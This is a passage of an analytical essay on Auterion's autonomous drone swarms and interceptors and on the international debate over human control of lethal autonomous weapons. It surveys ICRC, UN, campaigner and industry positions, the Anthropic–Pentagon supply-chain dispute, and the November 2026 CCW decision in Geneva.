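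Air defence has used the first two arrangements for decades. The American Patriot missile system can select a target but fires only when a person presses a button, according to The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*, while the Phalanx gun, which protects ships from missiles, can fire unless a person overrides it. Newer products also vary in how much human control they require. *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Guardian 3 interceptors from Powerus, a rival of Auterion, launch as soon as a threat is detected. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptors that needs a human only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal.

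A guard would often have time to confirm a single shot. Safronov gives a range of five kilometres and a speed of 60 metres a second for an interceptor similar to Talon. If a radar detects a drone five kilometres from a stadium, approaching at 50 metres a second, the guard can take 30 seconds to decide and the interceptor will still meet the drone almost two kilometres from the stadium. But if twenty drones arrive together, they reach the stadium in 100 seconds, and the guard has less than five seconds for each. Speed is therefore a much stronger argument for automatic launches here than for strikes on parked vehicles, which can usually wait.

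A mistake is also usually less serious morally. Many people object to autonomous weapons because a machine would decide to kill a person, but an attack drone has nobody on board. Waiting for approval can even lead to deaths if the drone gets through. Interceptors can still endanger people. One above an airport could mistake a helicopter for a drone, and falling wreckage is more dangerous over a full stadium than over a trench. Someone who accepts Meier's limit for strike drones could reasonably accept automatic interceptors, provided that the interceptors can reliably tell crewed aircraft from uncrewed ones and that a person decides when and where to switch them on.

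The two kinds of weapon may be hard to keep separate. Meier told McElroy that he expects air defence and ground attack to converge, and the Nemyx launcher already fires interceptors, FPV drones and medium-range strike drones. An army that allows automatic launches against incoming drones would have much of the equipment it needs to do the same against trucks. The human decision that CPM Defence Network describes applies to every target, in the air or on the ground. If Auterion relaxes that requirement for interceptors, it will need a separate rule for the launcher's other drones.

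### More than 100,000 systems

According to Meier, Auterion shipped over 30,000 units in 2025. In July 2026 he put the 2026 total at more than 100,000, including the Airlogix drones and 50,000 with SkyFall. That total presumably includes undelivered orders, since Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* that deliveries of the SkyFall drones began only in July.

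The SkyFall drones use the terminal guidance that Meier described in 2024. But Auterion said at the Nemyx launch that every Skynode unit it was delivering could receive the swarm upgrade. An army could then go from one drone per operator to twenty without buying new aircraft.

Upgrades could also help Auterion enforce a limit. For example, it could require an operator to mark every target separately before Nemyx will attack it, though a customer with its own engineers might find a way around this. Biggs pointed out after the Munich test that whoever controls the software updates has "real leverage" over the drones. PX4's developers have no such control because its licence is open.

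## The international debate and where Meier stands in it, to November 2026

Meier has made no known public statement about a ban on autonomous weapons, a treaty to regulate them or the campaigns for either. He has also made no known comment on the talks between states in Geneva about these weapons, held under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). His silence doesn't show support or opposition, because someone with serious concerns about machines that pick targets could want a treaty against them or could fear that democracies would obey it while Russia did not.

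None of the people and organisations in this debate seems to have responded to Meier. Their arguments are general, but they still bear on his products because they lead to different verdicts on three kinds of attack: a drone striking a tank that its operator marked, a swarm striking a group of vehicles that its operator assigned to it, and a drone searching an area and picking a target by itself.

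Drones that pick their own targets have already killed people in Ukraine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten that hit a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two combatants, probably the first such deaths. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

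### The Red Cross's definition and rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has the most detailed proposal. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A landmine is a crude example. Once a person switches the weapon on, its sensors trigger an attack whenever something matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The user doesn't choose the particular object and probably won't know when or where the attack will happen.

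The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in "locking on" to targets defined beforehand. It therefore does not cover a drone that attacks a marked tank, or a swarm if the operator marked every vehicle. But if the operator orders the swarm to destroy a convoy and the software works out which vehicles belong to the convoy, the software is selecting targets, and the swarm is probably an autonomous weapon.

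The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and to take precautions. The ICRC holds that people must make these judgements themselves. With an autonomous weapon, people have to make the judgements when they activate it, for every attack it might carry out anywhere in its area while it is active. For example, a crew that sends a drone to search ten square kilometres for an hour would need good reason to think that anything it might attack there during that hour would be a lawful target. This may be possible over open sea, but it's very hard around a village.

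The ICRC therefore wants a treaty with two tiers. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately understand, predict and explain, and those that target people directly. It would allow the rest only against things that are military by nature, and only where no civilians are present. That includes tanks but not, for example, a farmer's pickup that has become a lawful target because it is carrying ammunition to the front. The treaty would also limit the area, duration and number of attacks. Where feasible, a supervisor would have to be able to switch the weapon off. Otherwise, the weapon would need a way to destroy or disarm itself.

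The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states, "The aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons." In this respect the ICRC is more permissive than Meier's stated limit. It could accept a drone that searches for enemy radars to attack over empty ground for a few minutes, since radars are military by nature. Meier's limit would exclude that drone if nobody had chosen the particular radar. Taken literally, his limit would also exclude everything the ICRC wants to ban, because all of those weapons select their own targets. Meier's expression of concern is not binding, however, while a treaty would bind the states that joined it.

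The ICRC is worried about swarms because complex behaviour can emerge from the interaction of many drones, so a commander can know only the probabilities of what they will do. It concludes that autonomous swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so already illegal. This conclusion doesn't apply to a swarm that waits for a person to approve each target. The position paper also doesn't cover software that helps people make decisions, which would include a program that finds and ranks targets for an operator. An operator with three seconds to judge each vehicle would still have to obey the laws of war, but the ICRC's proposed rules for autonomous weapons would not address the lack of time.

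### Who may decide that a person dies

UN Secretary-General António Guterres objects to lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) on moral and legal grounds. The term usually means weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, though states have not agreed on a definition. In May 2025 Guterres called these weapons "morally repugnant" and said international law should prohibit machines with "the power and discretion to take human lives without human control", according to UN News' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’*.

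A drone locked on to a marked tank has the power to kill the crew, but no discretion about whom to kill. But if jamming has cut its link, it is beyond human control for the last part of the flight. Whether Guterres's words cover this drone depends on whether control means making the choice or being able to reverse it. He also said, "We cannot delegate life-or-death decisions to machines," which suggests the choice matters more. On that reading, he would accept the drone with a marked target, and a swarm that only divides marked targets among its drones, but not a drone that picks people to kill. In August 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, jointly described "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" as a moral red line.

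Davide Scaramuzza, a robotics researcher who works on drones in Zurich, where Meier created PX4, has made a similar demand. According to University of Zurich (2023), he and many colleagues signed a letter asking the Swiss government to ensure that algorithms never decide whether people live or die.

Taken literally, this is stricter than the ICRC's proposal. A Russian tank usually has a crew of three. If software selects the tank, an algorithm has decided that those three people should die, so the letter would rule out the attack. The ICRC would restrict such a weapon but not ban it, because the weapon targets a vehicle. It points out that states treated mines the same way, banning those that a person sets off and leaving anti-vehicle mines legal.

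The ICRC's legal reason for the distinction is that a tank's status is likely to stay the same between activation and attack, while a soldier can be wounded or surrender at any moment. This is a good reason to expect fewer unlawful attacks on tanks than on people. But someone who thinks a machine should never make the decision, however rarely it makes a mistake, can accept this reason and still object.

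Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of about 270 organisations, raises an objection of this second type. It campaigns against "digital dehumanisation", which its website explains as "how technology reduces human value". The concern is that a sensor turns a person into data, such as a patch of heat that moves in a certain way, and that a match with a profile is then enough for the weapon to kill them. The objection applies most clearly to drones that hunt people.

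A drone sent at a marked target seems to avoid this problem, since a person looked at the target first. It is less clear whether a swarm does when its operator approves a ranked list of vehicles at a glance, because the operator may know little more about the people inside than the software does.

### What makes human control meaningful

Governments and campaigners often ask for *meaningful human control*, the disputed standard that people must have real, informed authority over each use of force. UN News reported that in 2025 it was still unclear how to write this standard into law.

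Ryan Gariepy, co-founder of the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics, suggests a practical test of human control in *Disarmament in Times of War*, an undated Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung interview. He argues that a weapon may technically be under human control if someone is ready to interrupt it, but that the control is meaningful only if the arrangement allows for people's reaction times and attention spans. His example is a safety driver who had to watch a self-driving car for hours and step in if necessary. The driver's attention lapsed, and the car killed someone crossing the road.

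Of the positions here, Gariepy's challenges Nemyx the most, because his test applies even when a person approves every target. An operator who marks one tank in a clear picture would probably pass, but one who has to approve twenty vehicles in a minute probably wouldn't. Gariepy would also ask where the weapon may operate, for how long, and how much force it may use.

Meier does not object to machines as such. He says they have already made life-and-death decisions in areas without civilians. He finds it morally objectionable to use them around civilians with no chain of responsibility, because everyone could then blame the code after a mistake. A drone that selects its own targets could therefore be acceptable to him in an area without civilians if particular people answered for what it did.

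Gariepy did not think the war in Ukraine weakened this view. He said the Ukrainians are defending their own soil, and that is "not the place" for a drone that can use lethal force autonomously. This is a reasonable reply to people who think a democracy under attack needs fewer limits, since many of the civilians at risk are its own citizens. They could answer that some parts of the front have hardly any civilians left. Gariepy also said that the drones in Ukraine were not "doing anything particularly fancy", which was no longer true of all of them by 2026.

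In November 2026 the German parliament's research service published *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme*, which lists criteria for human control. They cover whether people understand the system, can predict what it will do, can monitor it and can intervene effectively, and whether someone is responsible for the result. The paper treats lost communication links and swarms as special cases. If a drone is jammed, any remaining control has to come from the operator's original choice and from knowing what the drone will do next.

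### The case for delegating more

Benjamin Tallis works for Helsing, a German defence company that makes drones and the AI networks that connect them with other weapons. Speaking for himself at a conference in May 2025, he argued that autonomous weapons are less new than their critics think, because military command has always meant delegating limited tasks. He said commanders trust trained and tested subordinates because they are predictable, and that for many tasks he sees no significant difference between delegating to a person and to a machine. His precedents included artillery fire at targets out of sight and a pilot's use of a fire-and-forget missile (transcript in Digital Watch, *Pre 10*, 2025).

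Meier's Javelin comparison uses the same type of missile, but he used it to mark a limit, while Tallis uses it to illustrate a principle that could extend much further. Tallis would readily accept a drone sent at a marked tank, or a swarm that attacks assigned vehicles. His principle could also permit a drone that selects its own targets, provided that people had set narrow bounds and tested it well. But in his examples a person has chosen a target, or at least a place to hit, so they are much weaker precedents for a drone that searches for something to attack.

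Tallis has two further arguments. The first is that more precise weapons kill fewer bystanders, and he contrasts them with the inaccuracy of past strategic bombing. He is right that precision reduces misses, but it doesn't help when the software has chosen the wrong target, because the drone will still hit what the software chose.

He also argued that an arms race is bad, but that "it would be worse should we lose that arms race" to authoritarian states. That is a good reason for democracies to have drones, but whether the drones should select their own targets depends on how much military advantage this brings. If Russian swarms that never wait for approval could regularly defeat swarms that do, more defenders would die under Meier's limit. But if the advantage comes mainly from resisting jamming, terminal guidance already provides most of it.

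Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE, an engineers' association, challenged the comparison with subordinates at the same event. A good subordinate understands what the commander is trying to achieve and adapts when circumstances change. Kaspersen said this becomes "nearly impossible" between a person and a machine, because the machine doesn't understand the context. She added that AI systems behave differently in different settings. A drone that performs well on a test range may therefore be less trustworthy in a town, which is a serious problem for an argument that rests on testing.

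A 2026 article in *Ethics and Information Technology* defends some off-the-loop systems, which attack with the human out of the loop. The easiest to defend are those that must react faster than people can. *Warfare* (2026) puts the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence in this group, because a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine".

As with interceptors against drones, this defence depends on a lack of time and on targets that are easy to tell apart from civilians. It gives much less support to a drone that looks for trucks. To defend that drone, one would have to show that it makes fewer mistakes than an operator with enough time to look.

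The Phalanx also shows that the labels are unreliable. Many accounts put the human on the loop because a crew can override the system. Gariepy puts the crew in the loop when they switch it on and on the loop while it fires, and *Warfare* puts them out of the loop. *Warfare* concludes that being on the loop and being out of it differ only in degree. If so, a rule that requires a human "on the loop" would achieve little unless it also gave that person enough time to act.

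### What a supplier may refuse

Auterion's code of ethics promises not to withhold its technology from democratic institutions. The American AI company Anthropic, by contrast, tried to restrict an elected government's use of its AI model, Claude. It asked for assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

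Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had made parallel designations under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

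A democratic argument for the Pentagon's refusal is that voters can remove a government that uses weapons badly but can't remove a company's executives. The reply is that a company that won't sell for a certain purpose isn't governing anyone, and the government can buy from somebody else. The two companies' positions are also less opposed than they look, because Auterion's promise is mainly about which customers to supply, while Anthropic's request was about uses. A company could supply every democracy and still refuse to provide software that selects targets. Auterion isn't known to have asked any government for an assurance like the one Anthropic requested.

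Germany could put Auterion in this position. Its government ordered the strike drones that Auterion is building with Airlogix. Eckert (2026) reported in *Autonome Waffen* in September that the government considers attacks without human involvement possible in principle and is pushing internationally for more latitude. If it asked Auterion for drones that select their own targets, the company would have to weigh its promise, which favours agreeing, against Meier's stated concerns.

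The appeals ruling also matters for any limit Auterion might enforce through software. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. If Auterion used updates to make Nemyx wait for separate approval of every target, the company would have similar influence over weapons an army already owned. An approval step that the customer accepted before buying would be easier to defend.

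### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

A treaty would settle some of these questions for every supplier in the states that joined it. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations at the CCW's review conference in November 2026. About 100 states supported legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

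The conference ran past its deadline on Friday 20 November, as Russia repeatedly raised objections and asked for small amendments. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the states agreed the next day to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Stop Killer Robots called this a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty.

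Both reactions are reasonable. After 13 years of discussion, governments have told their experts to draw up rules within two years. But they left open whether the rules will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

The experts' definition will matter a great deal to Auterion. If they adopt the ICRC's definition, drones that attack marked targets will fall outside the rules, and so will swarms whose operators approve every target, however quickly. If the text requires meaningful human control over each attack, it could also limit how many targets one person may approve per minute.

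The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Either country can still use the consensus rule to keep the 2028 text from becoming a treaty.
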